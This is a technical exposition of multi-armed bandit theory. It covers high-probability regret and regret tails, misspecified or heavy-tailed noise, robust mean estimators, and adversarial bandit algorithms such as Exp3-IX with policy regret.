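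A risk-averse user who wants to keep the average of R_T² low therefore can't rely on an algorithm tuned for expected regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a related result for normal rewards as an exercise. If a learner's expected regret is at most 1 + p times the Lai–Robbins value in the long run, with p between 0 and 1, the variance of its regret must grow about as fast as T^(1−p) on the worst problems. At p = 1, where expected regret can be twice the minimum, the result no longer implies that the variance grows like a power of T.

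This is consistent with sublinear regret with high probability. For a fixed δ such as 0.05, the central limit theorem implies a bound of order ln T. The learner is also Hannan-consistent, because √(2 ln t) keeps growing and every lock-in eventually ends. But the probability that regret exceeds a small fixed fraction of T falls slowly. It is about 1/T on the logarithmic scale, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many rounds.

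If the learner's average reward is far below the oracle's after a long run, the cause is almost certainly the learner's choices rather than noise in the rewards. Over 10,000 rounds, the probability that the average noise is below −0.1 is at most exp(−50), or about 2 × 10^(−22). With a gap of 0.5, the probability that UCB plays the best action in only one of those rounds is at least 8 × 10^(−7).

Whether such odds matter depends on how many learners are running. Someone who runs a single experiment can ignore a chance of one in 81,000, but a company that runs a separate learner for 1,000 rounds for each of 100 million users should expect more than 1,200 of them to receive the worse option in all but one round.

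### More exploration

UCB abandons the best action too easily because its margin, √(2 ln t/n), is only just large enough to make expected regret logarithmic. Fan and Glynn replace ln t with a larger function f(t). If f(t) = (1 + b)·ln t, the tail with normal rewards becomes

P(R_T > x) ≈ x^(−(1 + b)),

and expected regret grows to 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins value. With b = 1, a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, expected regret rises from about 55 to about 111. The probability that one bad first reward hides the best action for the whole run falls from one in 233 million to about one in 10^15. The earlier UCB with δ = 1/T has roughly this margin, because its L is then 2 ln T plus a constant.

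If f(t) is a power of t, the tail becomes exponential. For f(t) = √t, the logarithm of P(R_T > x) is about −√x, but expected regret is about (2/Δ)·√T, or 4,000 in the example.

No algorithm can avoid this trade-off between expected regret and the probability of large regret. Suppose that on every problem in a class, a learner plays any given worse action in more than T/K rounds with probability at most about exp(−f(T)), where f(T) grows at least as fast as ln T but more slowly than T. Fan and Glynn prove that, for normal rewards, the learner must then play each worse action at least about 2f(T)/Δ² times on average. The classical Lai–Robbins bound is the special case f(T) = ln T.

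### The full trade-off

Simchi-Levi and colleagues map the curve for all polynomial rates. Its basis is an inequality for two actions with normal noise. Take a problem and an altered version in which the best action has become the worse one. For large T,

ln P(R_T > x) ≥ −C·(expected regret on the altered problem),

where x may be any amount up to a fixed fraction of T, and C depends on the two problems but not on T. A learner protects itself against a misleading start by continuing to test an action that looks bad. On the altered problem the action really is bad, and those tests are wasted. The less a learner is willing to waste there, the more often it falls for bad luck here. In particular, if expected regret is logarithmic on every problem, the probability of linear regret can shrink only like a power of T.

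Suppose a learner's expected regret is at most of order T^α in the worst case over all problems and at most of order T^β on each fixed problem, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary UCB has α = 1/2 and β = 0. For 1/2 ≤ α < 1 and 0 < β ≤ α, the table gives the largest possible value of ln(1/P(R_T > x)) for large x, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Larger values mean lighter tails.

| | Learner knows T | Learner does not know T |
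|---|---|---|
| On a fixed problem | T^β | x^β |
| On the worst problem | the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and T^β | the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and x^β |

Knowing the horizon helps on a fixed problem because the learner can use a margin suited to round T from the start. An anytime learner has a smaller margin in early rounds, so less bad luck is enough to mislead it until round x. With β = 1/2, T = 1,000,000 and x = 10,000, the entries are 1,000 for the learner that knows the horizon and 100 for the anytime learner.

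Simchi-Levi and colleagues also give algorithms that reach these limits. For a known horizon, they use successive elimination with a margin equal to the smaller of

η₁·(T/K)^α·√(ln T)/n and η₂·√(T^β·ln T/n),

where η₁ and η₂ are positive constants. The second expression applies during the first plays of an action and is very large. With α = β = 1/2, two actions, a million rounds and both constants equal to 1, the margin after one play is 118, compared with 5.3 for ordinary UCB with ln T in its margin. No plausible first reward can then eliminate the best action. Later the first expression takes over and shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, which keeps the worst-case regret near √T.

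The probability of linear regret now shrinks like exp(−c·√T) for some constant c, up to logarithmic factors, but the learner has higher regret on easy problems. With a gap of 0.5, it needs about 10,500 plays of the worse action to eliminate it, so its regret is typically about 5,300, compared with about 55 for ordinary UCB.

### One learner for every δ

The first expression in the table's bottom row also determines how a gap-free bound depends on δ. For α = 1/2, it limits the tail to about exp(−x/√T), and setting this equal to δ gives x = √T·ln(1/δ). The earlier gap-free bound for UCB, which receives δ as an input, depends on 1/δ only through the square root of a logarithm.

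Lattimore and Szepesvári give a short proof that a single learner's regret bound must include the full logarithm. The proof assumes that the learner's expected regret is at most B·√((K − 1)T) on every problem with normal rewards, σ = 1 and gaps of at most 1. It starts with a problem in which one action is better than all the others by Δ. Some worse action a is then played at most (B/Δ)·√(T/(K − 1)) times on average, since otherwise expected regret would exceed the assumed bound. The proof then raises the mean of a by 2Δ, so that a becomes the best action by Δ.

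Each play of a adds (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ² to the evidence that distinguishes the two problems. The total is at most 2BΔ·√(T/(K − 1)). The learner makes a serious mistake if it plays a in at least half of the rounds on the first problem, or in fewer than half on the second. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which remains informative for very small probabilities, the probabilities of these two mistakes add up to at least

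½·exp(−2BΔ·√(T/(K − 1))).

Either mistake costs at least ΔT/2. Choosing Δ so that the sum equals 2δ shows that, on one of the two problems, the learner has with probability at least δ a regret of at least

(1/(4B))·√((K − 1)T)·ln(1/(4δ)).

This holds as long as the expression does not exceed T/4, the cap that comes from limiting Δ to 1/2.

So no single learner can have a bound of the form B·√((K − 1)T)·ln(1/δ)^p with p < 1, including p = 1/2, that holds for every horizon, every δ and every such problem. Integrating such a bound over δ would limit expected regret to at most a constant times √((K − 1)T), and the result above would then contradict the bound for small δ and large T. Lattimore and Szepesvári suspect that p = 1 is attainable, and the algorithms of Simchi-Levi and colleagues achieve it up to factors logarithmic in T.

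The difference grows as δ shrinks. Between δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, the factor ln(1/(4δ)) rises 3.9-fold and its square root only 2-fold. A learner that receives δ in advance can have the square root because it explores more when δ is smaller, and it pays for this with higher expected regret. It can't do better than the square root either. If δ·T is at most √((K − 1)T·ln(1/(4δ))), then for every learner there is a problem on which, with probability at least δ, regret is at least

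¼·√(½·(K − 1)·T·ln(1/(4δ))),

again as long as this does not exceed T/4. For ten actions and a million rounds, the condition covers every δ up to about 0.0058. A user who can name the acceptable failure probability before the first round should therefore do so.

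## Noise with heavier tails or a larger scale than assumed

The learners in the previous section were given the noise distribution. In practice σ is an estimate or a guess, and the noise may not be sub-Gaussian. Setting σ too high increases regret by a constant factor, but setting it too low can make expected regret grow as a power of T instead of logarithmically.

### A scale that is too small

Suppose a learner builds its intervals with σ, but the noise has a larger scale σ₀. An interval of half-width σ√(2L/n) can then miss the true mean with probability up to 2·exp(−L·σ²/σ₀²), instead of the bound 2·exp(−L) used in the proof. In the earlier example with ten actions, a million rounds and L = 19.8, suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 but the learner assumes 0.5. Each interval then extends 3.1 standard errors from the average instead of 6.3, and misses the true mean about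 once in 600 cases. The proof requires ten million such intervals to hold at once.

A typical run does not reveal the error. Fan and Glynn show that UCB's number of plays of a worse action, divided by ln T, converges to 2σ²/Δ², where σ is the assumed scale, not the real one. A learner with too small a σ therefore explores less than a correctly tuned one and has lower regret in most runs, but higher regret in the runs where it abandons the best action.

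The previous section's calculation carries over with one change. The assumed σ determines how many low rewards it takes for UCB to abandon the best action, but the real σ₀ determines how likely they are. This multiplies the tail exponent of −1 by σ²/σ₀². For two actions with normal rewards, Fan and Glynn prove that the result is exact:

P(the learner plays the worse action more than x times) ≈ x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

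If the true standard deviation σ₀ is even slightly larger than the assumed σ, expected regret grows at least roughly as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²), regardless of the gap. The exponent is 0.17 when σ₀ is 10% larger than σ, 0.75 when it is twice σ, and 0.89 when it is three times σ. The result also holds for Thompson sampling with the wrong variance.

In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, a learner that assumes σ = 1 avoids the best action for the rest of the run if that action's first reward is 5.76 below its mean. This happens in one run in 233 million if σ really is 1, but in about one in 500 if σ is 2. Each such run loses about 500,000, so when σ is 2 these runs add about 1,000 to expected regret, while regret in a typical run is about 55. Over a billion rounds they add about 130,000, and typical regret rises only to 83.

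The learner still has sublinear regret with high probability in the minimal sense that the chance of linear regret tends to zero. But when σ₀ = 2σ, that chance falls only like T^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

When the noise scale is uncertain, it is safer to overestimate σ, because too large a σ does much less damage than too small a one. The main term of the regret bound is proportional to σ², so doubling a correct σ quadruples that term. Fan and Glynn's remedy, which multiplies the ln t in UCB's margin by 1 + b, is equivalent to using a larger σ. It keeps expected regret logarithmic for all sub-Gaussian noise with variance parameter up to (1 + b)σ².

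### Rewards that depend on earlier rewards

Conditionally sub-Gaussian noise must have mean zero given everything that happened before. Rewards that drift up and down violate this even if each reward, taken alone, has the assumed distribution.

Fan and Glynn analyse actions whose next reward equals a constant, plus β times that action's previous reward, plus fresh normal noise, with β between 0 and 1. The average of many such rewards has a variance about (1 + β)/(1 − β) times that of independent rewards, because neighbouring rewards are correlated. This has the same effect as underestimating σ² by this factor. Even if the learner knows the variance of a single reward exactly, the exponent of the regret tail is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β). Expected regret therefore grows at least about as fast as T^0.33 with β = 0.2, and T^0.67 with β = 0.5. In their simulations, the tail matched this exponent.

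Regret has a lighter tail when rewards are 0 or 1 and independent, but correlation removes this advantage. Suppose the best action gives a reward of 1 in 80% of plays and the second-best in 70%. With independent rewards, the regret of KL-UCB has a tail exponent of −1.34. If the best action instead gives a 1 with probability 0.875 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0, its long-run rate is still 80%, but the exponent becomes −0.58. Extra exploration can again restore logarithmic regret for rewards correlated in this way, if the correlation is not too strong.

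### When nobody can put a limit on σ

Rounding up requires an upper limit on the scale. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2021) study the case without one in *Letting go of logarithmic regret for statistical robustness*. They prove that if a learner's expected regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every sub-Gaussian problem, whatever its scale, then its expected regret divided by ln T tends to infinity on every problem. The same is true for bounded rewards of unknown range.

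A learner can miss a large reward that is rare. If any worse action gives an extra 10,000 with probability 1/10,000, its mean rises by 1, which may make it the best action, but a learner that plays it 1,000 times never sees the extra reward in about 90% of runs. Making the extra reward rarer and proportionally larger keeps the mean the same and can make the evidence per play as small as we like. The Lai–Robbins bound requires a number of plays equal to ln T divided by this evidence, so no fixed multiple of ln T is enough.

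In theory, guarding against an unknown noise scale adds little regret. Ashutosh and colleagues replace the margin σ√(2 ln t/n) with √(f(t)·ln t/n), where f grows without limit but more slowly than any power of t. Since f(t) eventually exceeds 2σ² for any σ, each worse action adds at most about 4·f(t)·ln t/Δ to expected regret from some round on. The choice of f matters in practice. If σ is 2, f(t) = ln t reaches the ordinary margin at round 2,981 and gives regret of order ln² T. The slower f(t) = ln ln t has a better long-run rate but takes about 10^1295 rounds to reach that margin. Ashutosh and colleagues suggest adding a constant based on a guess at σ, which helps if the guess is good and otherwise does no lasting harm.

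### Why the plain average fails

Some rewards have no sub-Gaussian scale at all. Investment returns, delays in computer networks and the value of online purchases can all produce occasional extreme observations. The usual weaker assumption is that the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + ε:

E[|η|^(1+ε)] ≤ v, with 0 < ε ≤ 1.

Here ε measures the tails, not accuracy as in earlier sections. The variance is finite for ε = 1 but can be infinite for smaller values. For example, a Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = x^(−1.5) for x ≥ 1 has infinite variance but satisfies the condition for every ε below 0.5.

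Under this assumption one observation can spoil an average. A single noise term above n·x moves the average of n rewards by x. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least one of the n terms is that large is at most

n·v/(n·x)^(1+ε) = v/(n^ε·x^(1+ε)).

Setting this equal to δ gives an error of (v/(δ·n^ε))^(1/(1+ε)), which grows like a power of 1/δ. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, prove that the average stays within this error if we replace v by 3v. They also show that the bound is tight up to a constant for a distribution that takes a large value with small probability and is otherwise zero.

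This makes UCB fail, because it needs failure probabilities that shrink like a power of t. With finite variance and δ = 1/t², the interval around the plain average is at least √(3vt) wide even for an action the learner has played in every round. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, a 2021 paper on problems with changing states, points out that the interval eventually becomes much larger than the mean rewards, and the learner ends up exploring at random.

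### Two robust averages

The truncated mean sets rewards larger than some cutoff B to zero before averaging. Suppose E[|X|^(1+ε)] ≤ u. Ignoring everything beyond B shifts the expected value by at most u/B^ε. The remaining rewards lie between −B and B and have a variance of at most u·B^(1−ε), so a Bernstein inequality, the type of bound that Freedman's generalises, applies to them. A higher cutoff reduces the shift but increases the variance. The two balance at B = (u·n/ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)), and the error is then at most

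4·u^(1/(1+ε))·(ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

with probability at least 1 − δ. (Bubeck and colleagues let the cutoff grow from one reward to the next, so the learner can update the estimate cheaply.)

The median of means divides the n rewards into k ≈ 8·ln(1/δ) blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The weak bound for the plain average implies that each block average exceeds the true mean by a certain margin with probability at most 1/4. The median exceeds the true mean by that margin only if at least half of the block averages do. If the blocks are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−k/8) ≈ δ.

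The table shows the error that these theorems allow in one direction for 10,000 rewards, when the relevant moment is at most 1.

| Estimator | ε = 1, δ = 0.05 | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 1/2, δ = 0.05 | ε = 1/2, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.077 | 17.3 | 0.71 | 966 |
| Truncated mean | 0.069 | 0.149 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Median of means | 0.245 | 0.517 | 0.90 | 1.48 |

At δ = 0.05 the plain average is competitive, and the median of means is worse because its proof has larger constants. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the plain average is useless. The table does not show a drawback of the truncated mean: its cutoff is centered at zero, so adding the same constant to every reward changes the estimate's accuracy and possibly the learner's choices. The median of means does not have this problem.

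### Regret with heavy tails

The proof for a finite list of actions works almost unchanged with either estimator. Let the interval after n plays have half-width v^(1/(1+ε))·(c·L/n)^(ε/(1+ε)), where the constant c depends on the estimator and L is the logarithm from before. On the good event the learner plays an action again only if its gap is at most twice this half-width, so

n ≤ c·L·v^(1/ε)·(2/Δ)^((1+ε)/ε).

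For ε = 1, c = 2 and v = σ², this is the earlier 8σ²L/Δ². The number of plays is logarithmic in T and in 1/δ for every ε > 0. Finite variance is enough to match the order of the sub-Gaussian bound, a result Bubeck and colleagues call remarkable.

With heavier tails, regret grows faster as the gap Δ shrinks. One worse action adds regret of order (v/Δ)^(1/ε)·ln T, and Bubeck and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the exponent 1/ε. With v = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the factor in front of ln T is 10 for finite variance (ε = 1), 100 for ε = 1/2 and 10 billion for ε = 0.1.

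The gap-free bound on expected regret is of order

K^(ε/(1+ε))·(vT)^(1/(1+ε)),

up to a logarithmic factor, and a lower bound matches it. Regret is therefore sublinear for every ε > 0: it grows like √T for ε = 1, T^0.67 for ε = 1/2 and T^0.91 for ε = 0.1. As Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, note, the rate becomes linear as ε tends to zero. If we ignore constants and logarithms, average regret reaches 0.01 after 10,000 rounds for ε = 1, after a million for ε = 1/2 and after 10^22 for ε = 0.1.

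When rewards are linear in d known features, regret grows with the same power of T. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove an upper bound that grows with d as d^((1+3ε)/(2(1+ε))) and a lower bound that grows as d^(2ε/(1+ε)). For finite variance, both give d√T. For ε = 1/2, they give d^0.83 and d^0.67, so the right power of d is still unknown. Earlier papers treated a weaker upper bound as optimal because they compared it with a lower bound for noise whose moment grows with d. The elimination method behind the new upper bound also has sublinear regret for Matérn kernels at every ε > 0. In the earlier example with two coordinates and ν = 2.5, the exponent of T in its regret is 0.64 for finite variance and 0.76 for ε = 1/2.

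### When the tails are unknown

These learners need to know ε and v (or u), which are hard to estimate from a small sample because they describe rare events. At the learning theory conference COLT 2025, Gianmarco Genalti and Alberto Maria Metelli posed an open problem that asked what regret rates are possible without this knowledge, which algorithms achieve them, and which extra assumption would best allow a learner to match the known-parameter rates. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, July 2026) answers the first two questions.

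Genalti and Metelli first consider a learner that knows ε but not u. They prove that if the variance is finite and regret grows like T^a in the worst case and like T^b on each fixed problem, then 2a + b ≥ 2. A learner with the usual worst-case rate √T would thus have linear regret on fixed problems, and one with nearly logarithmic regret on each problem, such as the rule of Ashutosh and colleagues, has almost linear regret in the worst case. If the two exponents are equal, the best value is 2/3. The cause is again that an action with mostly small rewards may have a rare, very large one, which the learner can rule out only by continuing to play that action.

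Explore-then-commit, the simplest learner from earlier, reaches this trade-off up to logarithmic factors. It plays all actions in turn for about K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) rounds and commits to the one with the highest median of means. This version uses neither u nor ε. With n of order T^(2/3) plays per action, the error of the estimate is of order T^(−2ε/(3(1+ε))), and the learner may lose this much in each remaining round. Total regret is therefore of order

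T^((3+ε)/(3(1+ε))),

up to logarithms and factors of K and u. The exponent is below 1 for every ε > 0.

| ε | Both known | Only ε known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.778 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.917 | 0.939 |

The table gives the exponent of T in the worst-case bound. The middle column gives the value at which the two exponents of the trade-off are equal. The last column gives the optimal exponent among learners that keep the T^(2/3) rate for finite variance.

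Sublinear regret for every fixed ε does not imply a sublinear bound that holds for all ε at once. Genalti and Metelli prove that for every learner without this knowledge and every horizon T, there is a problem with ε between 0 and 1 on which the regret, relative to the size of the rewards, is at least a constant times T. This is consistent with sublinear regret for each fixed ε because the ε of that problem can shrink as T grows. For ε = 0.01, the upper bound on average regret falls like T^(−0.0066), so halving the bound takes more than 10^45 times as many rounds.

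### Which rewards allow adaptation

The third question is what extra assumption would help. Earlier work had found that it helps if rewards are symmetric around their mean or if, roughly, the best action's extreme rewards are mostly negative. Neither assumption covers Pareto rewards, although one existing algorithm performed well on them.

Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, published in November, propose a condition on the best action alone. Choose any set of its possible rewards with small total probability p, and suppose that the learner has not yet seen any of them. Let b be the part of the mean that these rewards contribute, measured relative to the mean itself, and let s² be the variance of the rest (times 1 − p). The condition, called visibility, is

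b ≤ a·√(p·s²) for every such set with p ≤ q,

where a and q are constants. After about 1/p plays, a reward with probability p has often not appeared yet, and the average of the others has a standard error of about √(p·s²). Visibility therefore means that the missing part of the mean is at most a fixed multiple of the uncertainty that the learner can already see in its data.

The condition fails for an action that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, except that once in a million plays, on average, it pays 10,000. Its mean is 0.01. After a million plays, the rare reward has not appeared in 37% of runs. In those runs the average is near zero with a standard error of 0.001, so the true mean is ten standard errors away, and the data contain no sign of it. Symmetric rewards satisfy the condition because losses as large as the missing gains would be equally common and would increase the variance.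 Pareto rewards satisfy it if their tail exponent is bounded away from 1. A version of the condition based on moments around zero also covers the two earlier assumptions.

Do and Nguyen's learner receives a, q and T. It estimates each action's centre by a median, discards a fixed number of the rewards farthest from that centre, and applies a UCB rule to the rest. If the best action is visible, then for each worse action the learner achieves a rate of the same order as if it knew that action's ε and v. Conversely, suppose a learner guarantees this rate for finite variance whenever the best action gives a fixed reward. Then for every distribution that violates visibility, with constants that depend on the guarantee, there is a problem on which the learner's regret grows like a power of T.

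Adaptation is possible for visible rewards and, up to constants, only for them. To guarantee logarithmic regret on all problems with a visible best action, the learner still needs to know a and q. If it doesn't know them, it can let its assumed a and 1/q grow slowly, which multiplies the regret by a factor that grows as slowly as we like. The trade-off for unknown σ is similar.

The constants are far from practical. With q = 1/4 and a million rounds, the learner plays each action 3,101 times before it starts to choose. For a = 1, a gap of 0.1 and rewards with standard deviation 1, the theorem's upper bound on the number of times a worse action is played is about 85 billion. The result determines which reward distributions permit adaptation, but not how to adapt at ordinary horizons.

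### From regret to the rewards received

A robust estimate improves the learner's choices but doesn't reduce the noise in the rewards the learner receives. The average reward still equals μ⋆ minus average regret plus average noise. The noise term is a plain average because the learner receives extreme rewards in full and can't truncate them or replace the average with a median.

For noise with mean zero given the past and conditional moments of at most v, the von Bahr–Esseen inequality states that E[|η_1 + … + η_T|^(1+ε)] is at most 2vT. Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average noise is at most

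(2v/(δ·T^ε))^(1/(1+ε))

in size. For v = 1, ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.117 after a million rounds, compared with 0.0027 for sub-Gaussian noise with σ = 1. It falls to 0.01 only after 1.6 billion rounds, compared with about 74,000. The bound also grows like a power of 1/δ, to 1.59 after a million rounds for δ = 0.001, and by Bubeck and colleagues' example no better general bound exists, apart from constants.

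When the gaps are large enough for regret to be logarithmic, almost all of the shortfall therefore comes from noise. Suppose, for example, that the best action is the one that pays 10,000 once in a million plays, and an oracle plays it a million times. The oracle has zero regret, but in 37% of runs it never receives the large reward, and its average reward is about 0.01 below μ⋆. The learner's average reward still converges to μ⋆ if its average regret vanishes, but over any realistic horizon the learner and the oracle may both stay far from μ⋆.

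## Other oracles: adversarial rewards, changing rewards and environments with states

Sublinear regret guarantees a high average reward only if the oracle's average reward is high. When each action has a fixed mean reward, the natural oracle always takes the best action. Without fixed means, there are several possible oracles, and their rewards can differ greatly. Suppose that action A gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and action B does the opposite. A learner that always plays A has zero regret against the best single action, because both actions average 1/2 per round. Against an oracle that takes the better action in every round, the same learner's regret grows by 1/2 per round on average.

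### Adversarial rewards

In the adversarial bandit problem, an opponent called the adversary chooses the rewards, which need not follow any probability distribution. The literature usually counts losses between 0 and 1, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. In each round the adversary assigns a loss ℓ_t(i) to every action i, and the learner picks an action and sees only that action's loss. The oracle is the best single action in hindsight:

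R_T = (learner's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any single action).

An oblivious adversary fixes all losses before the first round, so the only randomness is the learner's own. The failure probability δ is taken over repeated runs on the same sequence of losses. The learner's average loss exceeds the best action's by exactly R_T/T, with no noise term.

A learner has to randomise in this problem. If the adversary can predict the next action, it can give that action a loss of 1 and all others a loss of 0. The learner then loses T over T rounds. The total loss of all K actions is also T, so the best action loses at most T/K, and regret is at least (1 − 1/K)·T. UCB is deterministic, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that its regret is linear on certain fixed sequences.

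### Why Exp3's estimates fluctuate too much

Exp3 keeps an estimate of every action's total loss. It plays action i with a probability p_t(i) proportional to exp(−η · estimated total loss of i), where η > 0 is the learning rate. Since it sees only one loss per round, it estimates the others by importance weighting:

ℓ̂_t(i) = ℓ_t(i)/p_t(i) if the learner played i in round t, and 0 otherwise.

This estimate is right on average, since its expected value is p_t(i) · ℓ_t(i)/p_t(i) = ℓ_t(i). With the best η, expected regret is at most √(2KT ln K) (Neu, 2015, *Explore no more*), which is about 6,790 for ten actions and a million rounds.

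In a single run the estimates can be far off. If an action has a loss of 0.5 and the learner plays it with probability 0.01, its estimated loss is 50 in about 1% of rounds and 0 in the rest. For a loss ℓ and a probability p, the variance of one estimate is about ℓ²/p. When p is of order 1/√T, the variance of the estimated total over T rounds can be of order T^(3/2), as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out. The typical error is then of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million rounds.

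One unlucky draw can add a lot of regret. With two actions and a million rounds, η is 0.00083 and the bound on expected regret is 1,665. Suppose the learner plays B with probability 0.0001 and draws it in a round when its loss is 1. B's estimated total loss jumps by 10,000. If B has a loss of 0 from then on and A has a loss of 1, A's estimated total grows by only about 1 per round, so the learner takes 10,000 rounds longer to return to B, which adds about 10,000 to its regret. Draws like this are why Exp3 can have linear regret in a fixed share of runs, as described earlier.

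### Exp3.P and Exp3-IX

Exp3.P adds β/p_t(i) to the reward estimate of every action i in every round, whether or not the learner played that action. Like UCB's margin, this bonus is large for actions that the learner rarely plays. It ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action's true total reward exceeds its estimated total by at most ln(K/δ)/β. Exp3.P also plays a uniformly random action in a fraction γ of rounds, which keeps every p_t(i) at γ/K or more and so limits the size of the estimates. Neu notes that this forced exploration typically takes at least on the order of √(KT) rounds. If most actions are bad, the exploration keeps adding regret at a steady rate even after the learner has found a good one.

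Exp3-IX has no forced exploration and changes only the denominator:

ℓ̃_t(i) = ℓ_t(i)/(p_t(i) + γ) if the learner played i in round t, and 0 otherwise.

IX stands for implicit exploration. According to *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026), explicit exploration biases the sampling of actions, while implicit exploration biases the loss estimates. The loss estimates in Exp3-IX are too low on average, especially for rarely played actions, so the learner is optimistic about those actions. No estimate can exceed 1/γ, and Exp3-IX sets η = 2γ, so a single draw divides an action's weight by at most e², or about 7.4. In the example above, the jump shrinks from 10,000 to about 1,940.

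Neu's proof that the estimates are never much too high takes only a few lines. Losses are at most 1, and z/(1 + z/2) ≤ ln(1 + z) for z ≥ 0, so

2γ·ℓ̃_t(i) ≤ ln(1 + 2γ·ℓ̂_t(i)).

Exponentiating and taking expectations given the past yields

E[exp(2γ·ℓ̃_t(i)) | past] ≤ 1 + 2γ·ℓ_t(i) ≤ exp(2γ·ℓ_t(i)).

For each action, the exponential of 2γ times the accumulated overestimate of its loss is therefore a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Markov's inequality and a union bound over the actions, with probability at least 1 − δ every action's estimated total loss exceeds its true total by at most ln(K/δ)/(2γ). The best action is therefore unlikely to look much worse than it is. The proof doesn't need a lower bound on p_t(i), the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality or Freedman's inequality.

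The bias has a cost, because estimates that are too low add about γKT to the regret bound. Balancing this against ln(K/δ)/(2γ) gives Neu's theorem. With one choice of γ for every δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ 2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1)·ln(2/δ).

For ten actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, this is about 24,400. The bound for Exp3.P with one tuning for every δ is about 31,000. If the user chooses δ in advance, the bounds are 20,600 for Exp3-IX and 37,500 for Exp3.P. A version of Exp3-IX with a shrinking γ does not require T in advance, but its bound is larger by a factor of √2.

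### How much room for improvement is left

Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, show that these bounds have nearly the right form. For every learner, every δ < 1/4 and every T of at least 32(K − 1)·ln(2/δ), there is a fixed sequence of losses on which, with probability at least δ/2,

R_T ≥ (1/27)·√((K − 1)·T·ln(1/(4δ))).

In the example this is only 141, so the constants differ greatly. The dependence on T and δ is the same as in the bound for a known δ, and the dependence on K is the same up to a logarithm.

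Their proof follows the earlier lower bound for normal rewards, except that in each round all actions share the same random loss, apart from small differences between them. The shared randomness hides these differences from a learner that sees one loss per round, but it cancels when we compare two actions in the same round, so it doesn't affect which action is best in hindsight. Since the bound holds on average over the random sequences, it holds for at least one fixed sequence.

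These sequences are surprisingly mild, since the same action is best in every round and, in the example, the losses within a round never differ by more than 0.0012. A learner that saw the losses of all actions could keep its regret bounded on such sequences, so the difficulty comes from the missing feedback.

The earlier lower bound for learners that do not know δ contains the full factor ln(1/δ). A second theorem extends this bound to fixed sequences of losses, changing only the constants. For a learner with expected regret of order √(KT ln K), such as Exp3-IX, the extended bound matches the second term of Neu's theorem up to a constant. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) proves matching upper and lower high-probability bounds for learners that pick m of d actions in each round.

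### When the adversary reacts

Neu's proof also covers an adaptive adversary, which chooses each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier actions. The oracle is then hard to interpret. Regret compares the learner's total loss with the total loss of the best single action, computed from the losses that actually occurred. Those losses might have been different if the learner had played that action throughout.

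*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes policy regret instead, which compares the learner's loss with the loss that the best single action would have had if the learner had played it from the start. Policy regret can grow linearly in T while ordinary regret is zero. Suppose there are two actions, and the adversary knows which one the learner is more likely to play first. Both actions have a loss of 0 in the first round. If the learner plays the more likely action first, both have a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise both have a loss of 0. Ordinary regret is always zero because the two actions always have the same loss. But with probability at least 1/2 the learner loses T − 1, while a player who always chose the other action would lose nothing. Expected policy regret is thus at least (T − 1)/2, whatever the learner does.

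A learner can even lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues describe a learner that finds an action after which the adversary always gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. If the learner repeats that action, its ordinary regret stops growing, although its losses are as high as possible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

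Sublinear policy regret is possible if the adversary remembers only the learner's last m actions. A fee for switching between actions is a simple example with m = 1. Arora and colleagues let any ordinary learner hold each chosen action for a block of τ rounds, and then report the block's average loss to it as if it were a single round. Only the first m rounds of a block can still depend on the previous block's action. If the ordinary learner has expected regret R(J) after J rounds, expected policy regret is at most

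τ·R(T/τ) + m·T/τ + τ.

For Exp3, the best block length is of order T^(1/3) and gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). With two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, blocks of 47 rounds give a policy regret bound of about 42,700, compared with 3,100 for Exp3's ordinary regret bound.

### Online convex optimisation

Some decisions are points in a continuous set, such as how to divide a portfolio among assets. In online convex optimisation the learner picks a point x_t in a convex set of diameter D, and the adversary picks a convex loss function f_t. The oracle is the single point x⋆ with the smallest total loss.

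Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, published in June, assume an oblivious adversary and strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative α. The learner sees the gradient of f_t at x_t plus sub-Gaussian noise ξ_t of scale σ. It moves against this observed gradient g_t, multiplied by 1/(αt). The standard analysis gives

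R_T ≤ Σ ‖g_t‖²/(2αt) + Σ ⟨ξ_t, x⋆ − x_t⟩.

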